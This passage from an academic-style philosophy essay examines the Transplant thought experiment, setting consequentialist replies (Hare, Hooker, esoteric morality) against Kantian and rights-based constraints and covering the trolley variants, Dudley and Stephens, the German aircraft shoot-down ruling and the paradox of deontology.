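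Hare imagined an archangel who could do all his moral thinking at the critical level because he had superhuman knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no bias towards himself. Human beings cannot do this, because we are short of time and information and easily persuade ourselves that what suits us is right. A surgeon with five dying patients is badly placed to decide whether this is the rare killing that would turn out for the best. If he thought at the critical level in a calmer moment, he would conclude that he should adopt a firm principle against killing patients and keep to it.

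McNaughton and Rawling (2007), in *Deontology*, call this kind of reply the "conformist" strategy, because it brings a consequentialist's conduct close to common-sense morality. They contrast it with a "defiant" strategy, which rejects common sense where it conflicts with consequentialism. They point out that a conformist still judges acts by their results, so he must say that someone with perfect knowledge and motives should never do less good than he could. Hare's archangel would operate, because he would know that the five transplants would work and that no further harm would follow.

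In what Byas calls two-tiered theories of punishment, legislators decide what to punish by looking at consequences, while judges and juries consider only whether the defendant is guilty. A judge who follows such a theory will never frame an innocent man. But Byas argues that legislators then face the same problem. Suppose vigilantes will brutally attack blasphemers unless the state punishes blasphemy, and modest fines would satisfy them. A legislator who looks only at consequences must pass an unjust law and harm peaceful people to placate a mob. A hospital could likewise have surgeons who never kill patients and a board that considers consequences, but the board would then have to decide whether one patient should be killed to save others.

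### Rule consequentialism

Rule consequentialists go further than Hare by changing the test of right and wrong. Brad Hooker gives the most discussed version in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). His criterion, which Caleb Perl quotes in *Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions*, is that an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Hooker measures this value in well-being and gives some priority to the worst off. Internalising a rule means believing in it and being disposed to follow it and to feel guilty about breaking it.

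So the surgeon should ask whether the best code would let surgeons kill one patient to save five, rather than what would happen if he operated. McNaughton and Rawling explain why it probably would not. The rules have to be simple enough for ordinary people to learn and attractive enough for most people to accept. A rule that allowed killing whenever it would do the most good might be disastrous, because people would misapply it and everyone would fear being killed. The best code would therefore contain a fairly simple rule against killing the innocent. The surgeon would act wrongly by breaking it, even if his killing stayed secret and saved a net four lives.

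An old objection is that this theory collapses into act utilitarianism. If a rule against killing sometimes prevents the best result, it seems that adding an exception for those occasions would always improve it, until the rule simply told people to do whatever is best. Hooker can answer that he evaluates rules by what happens when people internalise them, including the resulting mistakes and fears, rather than by what would happen if everyone followed them perfectly. The exception would do good if surgeons applied it only when killing was really for the best, but actual surgeons would also apply it when it wasn't.

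It is harder to explain why someone who cares about good consequences should follow the rule when he knows that breaking it would do more good. Perl, in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, says that this problem threatens earlier defences of rule consequentialism, such as John Harsanyi's, which recommended rules for their effects on people's expectations and incentives. An act consequentialist can agree about those effects and recommend the same rules as a practical guide. Hooker avoids the problem because he thinks the best argument for his theory is that it matches and ties together our moral convictions better than its rivals do. One of those convictions is that the surgeon may not kill.

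### Can one secret act damage trust?

Act utilitarians have trouble with goods that depend on what many people do. Bentham noticed the problem in the case of taxes. If one person fails to pay a small bill, the government may still provide the same services, so it is far from certain that he does any harm. But if everyone stopped paying, there would be no courts or defence. Bentham treated the certain harm of everyone's failure to pay as a reason to call the single failure mischievous.

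An act utilitarian, however, distinguishes what will happen if one person does something from what would happen if everyone did. Smart discusses an example from the American philosopher Richard Brandt, in which the government asks people in wartime England to heat their homes to no more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. A Frenchman living there reasons that nearly everyone else will comply, so he will do no harm by keeping his house at 70. Smart agrees that he ought to do this if he can keep it secret, but thinks other people should condemn and punish him if they find out.

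In a community of only utilitarians, the Frenchman could not rely on everyone else to comply, because they would all reason as he does. Smart suggests that each person should disobey with the same small probability, chosen to maximize the comfort gained minus the damage to the war effort. He expects this probability to be so close to zero that people would just obey. Still, the same method would let a community of utilitarian surgeons carry out a few secret killings if the good these did outweighed the damage to public trust, and a deontologist would object to even a few.

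Perl uses the sheriff case to argue that the value of a pattern of acts can bear on what one person must do. A society in which people trust the courts is much better off than one in which they avoid them, but one sheriff can neither destroy nor restore that trust by himself. It depends on the conduct of many officials over a long time. An act consequentialist can say that the sheriff, given what he knows, should not risk being caught framing someone. But if he really can get away with it, his act has a negligible effect on trust. So if the value of trustworthy courts makes the framing wrong even then, it must be because of the pattern of conduct his act belongs to.

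The surgeon's refusal is likewise part of a pattern in which doctors do not treat one patient as a supply of organs for others. Every patient benefits from this pattern, including the five. Perl may underestimate how much one person can do, since a single notorious surgeon could frighten a whole country. But this fear helps the act utilitarian only when the killing might be exposed, and the argument from patterns is meant to work even when there is no chance of exposure.

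It raises the question of which patterns matter. If merely possible patterns matter, right and wrong depend on what would happen if everyone accepted a certain rule. Parfit objected that universal acceptance of pacifism would probably make things go best, so a theory like this would require pacifism even in a world where other people are violent. Gideon Rosen imagined a gremlin who would cause a catastrophe if everyone ever agreed on a moral code, unless they agreed on something like the code of the Roman aristocracy under Caligula. Under such a theory, the gremlin's existence would make it permissible to beat slaves, even though the agreement never happens and he never acts. Hooker asks for acceptance by an overwhelming majority instead of everyone, but a slightly different gremlin example could raise the same problem.

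If only actual patterns count, the gremlin who never acts is irrelevant. But then a person in a world of constant war, where nobody cooperates, would seem to have no duty to keep a promise, which many people find hard to accept. Perl thinks the objection to counting merely possible patterns is sound, but that this objection to counting only actual ones begs the question. It relies on the assumption that our intuitions show how moral facts would change if people's conduct had different consequences, which rule consequentialists already have reason to deny.

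Perl illustrates the reason with two rules about toes. One allows you to sacrifice a stranger's toe to save a life, and the other allows it only with the stranger's consent. If everyone accepted the rule that requires consent, people might take more risks because their bodies were secure, or fewer because they could not rely on others to save them. An economist might find out which by studying societies with different expectations, but most of us have firm opinions about the toe without any such study. Perl suggests that rule consequentialists can follow Mill, who thought that mankind had been learning throughout its history what effects actions tend to have, so individuals can rely on rules whose effects they have never measured.

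In *Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions*, Perl uses the same ignorance to argue against Hooker's defence of rule consequentialism. If rule consequentialism is true, whether a surgeon may take organs depends on what would happen in a society that accepted one rule or another. Someone who does not know this cannot use his conviction that the surgeon acts wrongly as evidence for the theory, even though the theory may also condemn the surgeon. Our ancestors may have happened to settle on the best rules, but we would need some reason to believe that they did. The rule against killing patients may be an easier case than the rule about toes, since the harm of losing trust in doctors is fairly obvious. But the more precise the rule, and the more safeguards a scheme for taking organs includes, the less anyone knows about its effects.

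### The perfectly secret killing

To test the appeal to side effects, suppose that nobody will ever find out about the operation. The surgeon works alone, his judgement in this case is reliable, and he will retire tomorrow and never again be able to harm anyone. The death will look natural. In the worked example, *p* is now zero, and the expected gain is 2.5 lives again. An act utilitarian has to say that the surgeon should operate, and Hare's archangel would agree. Only Hooker can still call the act wrong, because the best code for everyone does not change when one surgeon can kill in secret.

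Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge utilitarian, accepted the general point behind this verdict in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought that a utilitarian may be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend to others, for example because doing it openly would set a bad example. Sidgwick added that it would usually be better if most people did not believe that secrecy can make an act right, since they would abuse the idea. So utilitarians might have to keep this part of their theory secret too. Philosophers call this view esoteric morality.

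Critics find this repellent. Bernard Williams called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suggests an elite who understand the real principles and rule over people who have been taught simpler ones. Rawls held that principles of justice must be public, so that everyone can know and accept the terms on which they live together. The young man in the clinic has a particular reason to object, because the surgeon could not explain the principle behind the killing to him, or to anyone like him, without destroying the conditions that made it right.

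Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer replied in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010) that if consequences determine what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what one should not do or advocate in public, because publicity itself has consequences. Consequentialists have no reason to accept the added requirement that moral principles be public. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also used esoteric morality to explain why we can disapprove of some implications of consequentialism and still have reason to accept the theory. Condemning a kind of act that nearly always does harm is useful, and the condemnation may be worth keeping even when a particular act of that kind was right.

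This position is consistent, and its offensiveness does not show that it is false. But it has a practical difficulty because, as Bentham's distinction makes clear, patients can feel alarm without being in danger. If they know that their doctors believe in esoteric morality, they have reason to be afraid even if no doctor has ever killed anyone. A doctor's assurance that he would never kill a patient would do little to reassure them, since he would say the same thing if he were willing to. A utilitarian who counts this fear has a reason to want doctors who sincerely reject the doctrine.

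### The wrong reason

Critics say that even when side effects give the verdict most people want, they give it for the wrong reason. In the worked example, the operation is wrong if the chance of exposure is 1 per cent and right if it is 0.5 per cent. The young man refuses and loses his life in both cases, yet the surgeon's duty to spare him depends on how hundreds of strangers would react to the news.

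Utilitarians can fairly object to the cruder complaint that they think murder is wrong only because it upsets people. In an ordinary murder, the main harm is the victim's lost years, and a utilitarian condemns the killer for that before considering the effects on anyone else. In Transplant, though, only the side effects could make the killing wrong for a utilitarian.

McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, put the objection in terms of justice. He accepted that the general happiness is relevant to which punishments we may inflict, but thought we must first answer the distinct and more basic question of whether a punishment is just. Byas gives reasons of this kind for thinking it perverse to punish the innocent man, and they would hold even if the secret never came out. Punishing him sacrifices him for other people's benefit, lets the rioters' bloodlust determine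 what is right, and uses the law to commit the kind of wrong the law is supposed to punish.

In the London Review of Books essay *Types of Intuition*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel grants that strict legal protections can be justified more or less plausibly by their long-term costs and benefits. But violating someone's right seems wrong in itself, not merely because it breaks a useful rule. Nagel asks whether this impression is an illusion built into our moral psychology.

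Hare's theory suggests that utilitarians might be able to explain why it feels wrong for the surgeon to kill the young man even in perfect secrecy. If parents and teachers succeed in giving people a firm principle against killing, those people will feel that killing is wrong in itself, without thinking about public trust. A utilitarian would therefore expect us to have this feeling whether or not rights have any importance of their own. A deontologist would expect it too, so the feeling alone cannot settle which of them is correct. To show that the surgeon wrongs the young man even in secret, a deontologist needs an argument that does not rest on the feeling alone.

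## Why does a Kantian refuse to kill the one?

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant tried to find a moral law for every rational being by reasoning alone, because he thought that feelings, upbringing and the peculiarities of human nature could never yield one. He called this law the categorical imperative, a command that holds whatever a person wants, and he gave several versions of it. Philosophers who discuss Transplant mostly use the Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". "Humanity" here means rational nature, the capacity to set ends for oneself and choose means to them.

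### Dignity and consent

Kant distinguishes things, which have worth only because somebody wants them or can use them, from persons, who exist as ends in themselves. Each of us necessarily regards his own existence this way, and every other rational being does so for the same reason. The surgeon therefore cannot claim this standing for himself and deny it to the young man.

Kant then distinguishes price from dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but what has dignity has no equivalent. A hospital that loses a scanner can buy another. If the young man dies, the survival of five patients, however welcome, does not replace him.

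The patients have dignity too, so the Kantian must still explain what it means to use someone merely as a means. Using people is often harmless. For example, patients use the surgeon to get well, and he uses them to earn a living. Kant's example of mere use is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he will break. The lender cannot share the borrower's purpose, because the scheme works only if the lender doesn't know about it. Kant thought attacks on another person's freedom or property were even clearer cases. Later Kantians, including Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, take from this passage the idea that we use a person merely as a means if we treat him in a way he could not agree to. Deception removes his chance to agree because he does not know what is happening, and force removes it because his answer makes no difference.

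The surgeon would treat the young man merely as a means by operating, because he would be using force. The young man could have offered his organs, but he said no, and he cannot consent to an operation that would go ahead whatever he says. By sending him home, the surgeon would fail to save the five patients from diseases he did not cause, but he would not use them or anyone else merely as a means.

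A Kantian cannot rest the argument on the young man's refusal alone. Kant remarked that if morality required only that we not do to others what we don't want done to ourselves, a criminal could use that rule to argue against the judge who punishes him. The test has to be what someone could agree to as a rational being. A utilitarian may then appeal again to the policy that the six would choose before they knew who was healthy, and R. M. Hare argued that Kant's formal theory allows a utilitarian reading. To answer this, a Kantian has to insist that only the young man's own, informed agreement counts.

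Consent mattered less to Kant than it does to many Kantians today, and even a willing organ donor would have troubled him. He held that a person may not maim or kill himself, because the humanity in his own person is not his to dispose of. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he even counted giving away a tooth for transplant into another person's mouth as partial self-murder.

### Perfect and imperfect duties

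The surgeon does owe his patients help, but Kant considered helping others an imperfect duty, one that leaves us some choice about how and how far to fulfil it. Perfect duties, such as the duty not to make lying promises, permit no exception for the sake of what we would like to do. Kant distinguished the two kinds with another version of the categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on a maxim (the principle behind an act) that we could will as a universal law. Nobody can even conceive of the lying promise as a universal law, because if everyone in need made such promises, no one would believe them, and the borrower would not get his loan. Kant admitted that the human race could survive if everyone followed a prosperous man's maxim of never helping people in distress, but the man cannot will this as a universal law because he will sometimes need help himself.

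The Formula of Humanity leads to the same division between perfect and imperfect duties. It forbids us to use people merely as means, and it also requires us to make their ends our own as far as we can. The surgeon has a perfect duty not to kill the young man under the first requirement, and an imperfect duty to help the five under the second.

The surgeon's refusal is justified because a perfect duty takes precedence when the only way of helping would violate it. The fact that helping is an imperfect duty is not enough to leave him free to let these particular patients die. If he had suitable organs in the refrigerator and went home without using them, he could not excuse himself by saying that he helps people on other days. Kant called humanity the "supreme limiting condition" of everyone's freedom of action, which suggests this order of priority, but a critic can fairly ask for an argument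 for it.

### Could a Kantian count lives?

In *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996), the American philosopher David Cummiskey accepted much of Kant's account of value but drew the opposite conclusion. Weinstock (2000), in *David Cummiskey, Kantian Consequentialism*, quotes the book's central question: how can concern for the value of rational beings lead us to refuse to sacrifice some of them when this would prevent greater losses of rational beings? Cummiskey wants us to promote the conditions that people need for rational agency, the most basic of which is staying alive, rather than produce as many rational beings as possible. On his view, this gives us a duty in exceptional circumstances to sacrifice an innocent person, perhaps ourselves.

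Cummiskey grants the Kantian even more in a later article, *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* (2011). Korsgaard holds that an action is an act done for the sake of an end, not just a way of producing a result, and that we use reason to judge the act and the end together. If no end could justify cutting up an unwilling man, doing so is wrong, and there is no puzzle about why its good results don't make it right. Cummiskey replies that Korsgaard has not yet shown which acts no end could justify. A consequentialist can will that everyone adopt his principle, since that would promote the good. Kant also thought that reason requires us to make other people's happiness our end. He held that perfect duties limit how we may pursue it, but Cummiskey says this is "exactly what needs to be shown and not just assumed".

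One Kantian reply is that Cummiskey misunderstands the kind of value persons have. Dean (2000), in *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism*, objects that Cummiskey first identifies something valuable and then asks how a rational agent should promote it. For Kant, to have value is to be the object of rational choice, so we cannot settle what is valuable before working out what to choose. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that it is better to speak of humanity's status than of its value. The young man's humanity makes him one of the people over whom our maxims must be universalisable. Similarly, a citizen's status as a voter obliges officials to count her ballot, but it does not oblige them to increase the number of voters, and counting five other ballots would not make up for discarding hers.

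Weinstock objects that a duty to sacrifice one rational being to save two makes sense only if it does not matter which individuals exist, as long as there are as many as possible. It would then be just as good to sacrifice one person to bring two new people into existence. Cummiskey avoids this by restricting his concern to people who already exist, which Weinstock considers ad hoc. The objection seems too quick, because a doctor can prefer saving two patients to saving one without having any interest in enlarging the population.

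Korsgaard's own answer is more radical. In *Natural Goodness, Rightness, and the Intersubjectivity of Reason* (2011), she replied to Cummiskey by objecting to aggregation, and she develops her objections at length in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025). She argues that whatever is good must be good for someone. Each patient's survival is good for that patient, but the sum of five survivals is good for nobody. She accepts that harms and benefits differ in size, so we should save one life rather than give chocolates to thousands of people, because the dying person has a stronger claim on us than any one of them. But if we save three people rather than one just because they are more numerous, she argues, we treat each of the three as equivalent to the one, and so give them all a price. For Korsgaard, we owe our duties to individuals, and we normally don't owe it to anyone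 to save as many lives as possible. G. E. M. Anscombe had made a similar point in a 1967 reply to Foot, asking which of the other five patients a doctor wrongs if he gives the whole supply of a scarce drug to one who needs it.

If Korsgaard is right, Cummiskey's argument fails from the start. But her view also implies that a rescuer with the scarce drug need not save the five, and many people will find that harder to believe than any verdict about the surgeon. A Kantian who accepts the replies from Dean and Bader instead can give the drug to the five and still deny that the young man's standing can be traded off against theirs. These replies do not prove that Kant was right about value, though, and Dean claims only that Cummiskey has given us no reason to abandon Kant's account.

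### Rights as side constraints

Robert Nozick used Kant's principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to explain rights as side constraints, which limit the acts a person may choose in pursuing a goal. Among the available acts that respect these constraints, the person should choose the one that best promotes the goal. Nozick rejected a "utilitarianism of rights," which would aim to minimize the number of rights violations. His view therefore forbids violating one right even to prevent several similar violations, which many philosophers find paradoxical.

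Suppose the surgeon could also phone other hospitals, with one chance in ten of finding a heart for the fifth patient. Operating on the young man leaves five of the six alive, doing nothing leaves one, and phoning leaves 1.1 on average. A utilitarian ranks all three options and operates. A surgeon following Nozick's instruction rules out the operation first, then ranks the other two options and phones. This differs from giving the killing a heavy weight. If the surgeon counted it as the loss of six additional lives, he would refuse to kill for five patients (5 − 6 is less than 1) but agree to kill for eight (8 − 6 is more than 1). Kamm (2013) explains in *Who Turned the Trolley?* that a side constraint has priority over the greater good and is not just one factor that weighs against it.

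Nozick, like Rawls, appealed to the separateness of persons, and he used it to defend these constraints. If we use one person for the sake of others, he gets nothing that makes up for his loss. But each of the five patients could say that he too has only one life and that nothing will make up for losing it. Separateness explains why we can't treat the young man's death as a loss to the group that is outweighed by the group's larger gain. To show why he in particular must not die, Nozick also needs the claim that the young man's body belongs to him and that the patients' need gives them no right to it.

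### Transplant, Footbridge and Switch

A constraint that forbids the operation might also forbid acts that most people accept. Kamm says the challenge for deontologists is to explain what the constraint on harming is, if it does not rule out turning the trolley. The usual test is whether a proposed constraint forbids killing the one in Transplant and Footbridge but allows the bystander in Switch to turn the trolley.

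| Explanation | Transplant | Footbridge | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a person merely as a means | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Negative duties outrank positive duties | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Doctrine of double effect | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Rights trump utilities, with no exemption | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Rights trump utilities, with an exemption for redirected threats | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

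Thomson suggested making the Kantian idea precise by saying that an agent uses one person to save five only if he could not have saved them had that person ceased to exist just beforehand. Without the young man, the surgeon has no organs, and without the large man on the bridge, nothing can stop the trolley. But the bystander in Switch could save the five just as well if the side track were empty. This test gives the right verdict in all three cases, but only because it depends on use rather than consent. The workman on the side track has not agreed to die either, so if lack of consent were enough to make a killing wrong, turning the trolley would be wrong too.

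Thomson then changed the case so that the side track loops back to the main line. In this version, the trolley would come round and hit the five if the workman's heavy body did not stop it, so the bystander needs the workman just as the surgeon needs the young man. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, and she concluded that the surgeon's use of the young man does not explain why the operation is wrong. A Kantian can reply that turning the trolley is also wrong in the loop version, and Thomson admitted that some people feel more uneasy about turning it there than in the original case.

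Foot explained her cases by the duties that correspond to negative and positive rights. Her tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as possible. The surgeon could help the five only by injuring the young man, and the negative duty not to injure is stricter than the positive duty to help. This explains Transplant and Footbridge, but the bystander in Switch also has to choose between killing one and failing to help five, so on Foot's account he must not turn the trolley.

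Foot's principle is also too permissive in some cases. Kamm imagines that the driver can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge into its path. The driver would otherwise kill five people, so Foot's principle allows him to press it, but to Kamm this seems as wrong as the operation. Foot also suggested that we would regard doctors as violating a negative duty if they left a beggar to starve because they wanted his body for research. The doctors would only be letting him die, so this is hard to explain unless their purpose matters more than she wanted to allow.

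The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harm that an agent intends from harm that the agent only foresees. The surgeon intends to cut up the young man, and the person on the bridge intends the trolley to hit the large man, whereas the bystander in Switch only foresees that the workman will die. Defenders of the doctrine may struggle to say how close a harm must be to the agent's aim to count as intended, but Foot showed why they need some such standard. In her example, potholers with a stick of dynamite are trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth. It would be absurd for them to say that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces".

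Foot's more serious objection concerns a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas. Making it will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would not help the doctors save the five, so they would not intend it, and the numbers are the same as in Switch. But it seems wrong to make the gas. Kamm adds the case of a driver who turns the trolley away from five people only because his enemy is standing on the other track. He is a bad man with an evil intention, but it does not seem wrong for him to turn the trolley.

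Thomson thought the answer had to involve rights. The simplest proposal is that the surgeon infringes the young man's right to life while the bystander infringes no right of the workman's. But if the main track were empty and the bystander turned the trolley onto the workman for no reason, he would certainly infringe the workman's right. The proposal therefore needs a reason why five people on the main track remove that right when five patients do not remove the young man's. Appealing to the permissibility of turning the trolley would be circular, since the right was supposed to explain what is permissible. Thomson also rejected the idea that track workers accept the risk when they take the job, since we would still turn the trolley if all six people were children.

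She concluded that the bystander probably does wrong the workman but may do so because of what she called a "distributive exemption". If something is going to do harm anyway, we may redirect it from more people to fewer, as long as our means do not themselves infringe a stringent right of those it will now hit. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas moving a trolley onto a side track does not in itself infringe anyone's. The surgeon does not redirect anything, because the patients' organ failure never becomes a threat to the young man. The exemption also allows turning the trolley in the loop version, but not making the gas, because its fumes are a new threat.

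This proposal fits the usual verdicts better than the others do, but it explains them less well. Thomson herself did not find it clear why redirecting a threat should be the only exemption. Kant's principle and the doctrine of double effect at least give a reason to object to the surgeon, though they have other problems.

### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson gave up the verdict that the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver 2011) sets out her argument, which begins by giving the bystander another option, turning the trolley onto himself. Morality does not require him to die for the five, but if he is unwilling to die for them, he may not make the workman do so. Without that option, a bystander who would not have sacrificed himself still cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to sacrifice someone else. If he would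 have sacrificed himself, the workman still need not be so generous and has not agreed to be. So the bystander must leave the switch alone. The driver must still turn the trolley, because otherwise he will kill five people instead of letting them die. This vindicates Foot's solution and removes the need to explain why Switch differs from Footbridge.

Shaver replies that a person may lack the standing to do something he ought to do. Suppose I would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. It may be indecent of me to blacken someone else's, but I should still do it rather than let five people die. Thomson could answer that people have a duty to give up a toenail but not their lives.

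That answer does not work against one of Kamm's examples. It seems permissible to put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off and kill someone else, even if I would not put it there if the trolley were going to bounce towards me. Shaver points out that the workman's lack of consent was part of the story all along, and most people still thought the bystander was allowed to turn the trolley.

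Accepting Thomson's new verdict leaves something to explain, because her principle implies that a driver who would otherwise kill five people may topple a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. If that is wrong, as Kamm thinks, it must be because of how the driver would kill the man, so we again need something like Kant's idea of use or Thomson's earlier condition on means.

### Two court rulings

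In July 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic. The four people aboard escaped in an open boat with two tins of turnips, about 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. On the eighteenth day, after seven days without food and five without water, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens suggested to the third man, Brooks, that one of them should die to save the rest. Brooks refused. Dudley then proposed drawing lots, but they never did, and nobody consulted the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was ill and weak. On the twentieth day Dudley killed Parker with Stephens's agreement. The three men fed on his body, and a passing ship rescued them four days later.

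In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the court held that two men who had killed and eaten a boy to survive were guilty of murder, and that necessity was no defence. The jury had found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten him, and that he would probably have died first. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, said that the boy had threatened nobody, so the men could not plead self-defence. He denied that a man may save his own life by taking an innocent person's, and thought that it may be a man's highest duty to sacrifice himself. He also asked who was to judge such a necessity, and how anyone could compare the value of lives. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

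The question about comparing lives is close to Kant's distinction between dignity and price. But Coleridge also feared that criminals would use a defence of necessity as an excuse, and a utilitarian could share that fear. Foot thought it would be better to save one person than none if it were absolutely certain that everyone would otherwise die, but she added that such certainty hardly ever exists in real life. She would still respect anyone who refused to kill.

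The German Federal Constitutional Court relied on human dignity more directly. The Aviation Security Act of 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people, if there was no other way to stop it. On 15 February 2006 the Court declared this provision void on two grounds. It held that the constitution did not give the federal government power to use the armed forces in this way, though it later took a less strict view on this point. It also held that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life in conjunction with the guarantee of human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects of an operation to save other people.

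The government's defenders had argued that the passengers would be dead within minutes anyway. The Court answered that the constitution protects human life regardless of how little of it is left. The Court also called it unrealistic to suppose that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane, and doubted that officials could be sure of the facts in the short time available. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but only by means the constitution permits, just as Kant's perfect duties limit imperfect ones. If only the attackers were on board, shooting down the plane would not violate their dignity, because the state would be holding them responsible for their own choices.

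By Thomson's test, though, the air force would not be using the passengers, because it could save the people on the ground even if the hijackers were alone on the plane. The passengers' deaths would be a side effect, like the patient's death in the hospital gas case. The Court must therefore have had a broader idea of treating people as objects, perhaps disposing of their lives without giving them any say. If that is wrong for everyone, it is hard to see how the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley. But the Court was deciding what the state may authorise by law, and it left open how the criminal law should judge a pilot who fired.

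## Why not violate one right to prevent five violations?

Suppose the five patients need organs because five people, acting separately, each poisoned one of them. The surgeon can prevent five murders by killing the young man. Each patient has the same right not to be killed as the young man, so if the surgeon refuses out of respect for that right, it will be violated five times instead of once. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Tenenbaum (2017, *Action, Deontology, and Risk*) believes the name first appeared in a 1991 article by Christopher McMahon.

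A critic of deontology can state the puzzle as an argument.

1. It is very bad for anyone to violate a person's right not to be killed.
2. Five such violations are worse than one, if nothing else is at stake.
3. Someone who accepts a goal, and can choose between two acts, should choose the act that achieves the goal better.
4. Operating leads to one violation and refusing leads to five.
5. So the surgeon should operate.

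Nozick answered that the argument assumes a "utilitarianism of rights", whereas he took rights to be side constraints, not goals. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who called these constraints agent-centred restrictions, thought that this left them without a rationale. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* quotes his definition, on which it is at least sometimes wrong to violate such a restriction even when doing so would minimise total violations of that same restriction and have no other morally relevant consequences. Because of the last condition, a deontologist cannot appeal to lost trust in doctors. Scheffler thought that these restrictions seem paradoxical because they conflict with the idea of rational choice in the third premise, and he eventually rejected them.

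To explain why the surgeon must refuse, a deontologist has to point to something other than how much the young man has to lose, because each of the five patients has as much to lose.

### The duty that I not kill

The most familiar explanation is agent-relative. The surgeon's aim should be "that I not kill", and he achieves it by sending the young man home. Each poisoner failed in the same duty, but their failures are not his. Williams's idea that each of us has a special responsibility for his own acts supports this explanation.

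Critics find such a defence self-centred. Chris Howard, whom Portmore quotes, calls it "self-indulgent" because it depends on a preference for keeping one's own hands clean. The five patients could reasonably ask why the surgeon's moral record should matter more than their lives.

The reply also has trouble when the killings to be prevented are the surgeon's own. In one of Thomson's versions of Transplant, the surgeon poisoned all five patients himself. The aim of killing as few people as possible then favours the operation, but Thomson still thought it wrong. Kamm describes an agent who has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a bystander and puts the body over it, and this killing seems wrong too. The deontologist could change the aim to "that I not kill now", but would then have to explain why the present killing matters so much more than the earlier ones. Côté (2021)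 notes in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* that deontologists disagree about such cases. He argues for minimising one's own violations on the ground that an agent's choices should be consistent over time.

Portmore thinks these difficulties come from misdescribing the duty. In his view, the surgeon has a duty not to treat anyone merely as a means. The surgeon already treated the patients that way when he poisoned them for their money, and a transplant can't undo that. The young man is the only one he can still choose whether to use.

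Portmore's antidote case shows how this differs from caring about clean hands. You have given Valentino two cubic centimetres of poison, twice the lethal dose. Yasmin has given one cubic centimetre each to Vladimir and Vasily. You then get two cubic centimetres of antidote, enough to save either your own victim or both of hers. Someone who wanted clean hands would save Valentino. Portmore thinks you should save the other two, even though Valentino's death will make you a murderer, because giving out the antidote does not use anybody.

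Portmore's answer works less directly for future killings. Suppose the surgeon knows that he will murder two other people tomorrow if he spares the young man today. Portmore says the surgeon should still spare him, because he could also refrain from killing tomorrow, and his best option is to kill nobody.

### A higher status for everyone

Kamm's explanation starts from the victim instead of the agent. If morality allowed the surgeon to kill the young man to minimise killings, it would be permissible to kill any of the six whenever doing so prevented enough other killings. If morality forbids it, all six have more of what she calls inviolability, which depends on what others may do to a person. The poisoners' victims keep this status even as they die, because the poisoners were not permitted to kill them. The surgeon cannot make anyone more inviolable by operating, since the number of murders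 does not affect what is permissible.

This explains why the constraint also applies when the five killings would be the surgeon's own. It also avoids the charge of self-indulgence, because the surgeon refuses out of respect for the young man's moral status.

But inviolability is only one kind of status. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that a morality which permitted minimising violations would give people greater "saveability", since others would have to do more to rescue them. The five patients might prefer that. Kamm therefore needs a reason to think that protection from being used expresses a person's importance better than a strong claim to be saved.

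A related worry is that even if it would be good for people to be inviolable, it doesn't follow that they are. McNaughton and Rawling, in *On Defending Deontology*, challenge attempts by Kamm, Warren Quinn and Thomas Nagel to defend constraints by appealing to value. They prefer a more traditional defence, in which the right does not depend on the good.

Portmore objects that inviolability has the wrong implications for promises. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, but he can help either Mark alone or both Bill and Frank. Most people think he should break his promise to Mark and keep the other two. But they don't think he should break it so that somebody else, David, can keep his own promises to Bill and Frank. If the constraint on breaking promises came only from Mark's status, it should not matter whether the other promises were Joe's or David's. Kamm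 could answer that the constraint on breaking promises has a different explanation from the constraint on killing. This seems reasonable, since Joe has to break a promise whatever he does, while the surgeon can send the young man home without attacking anyone.

### What the surgeon owes to his victims

Steuwer (2022), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, combines elements of both explanations by keeping the agent at the centre but focusing on his relation to his would-be victims. The surgeon owes it to the young man not to kill him, much as a debtor owes money to a particular creditor. The debtor can't settle his debts to five people by robbing a sixth, even if he would owe less in total afterwards. Steuwer argues that a relational account can explain why we may not minimise our own violations, and that it isn't excessively self-concerned, because the agent is thinking about the victim.

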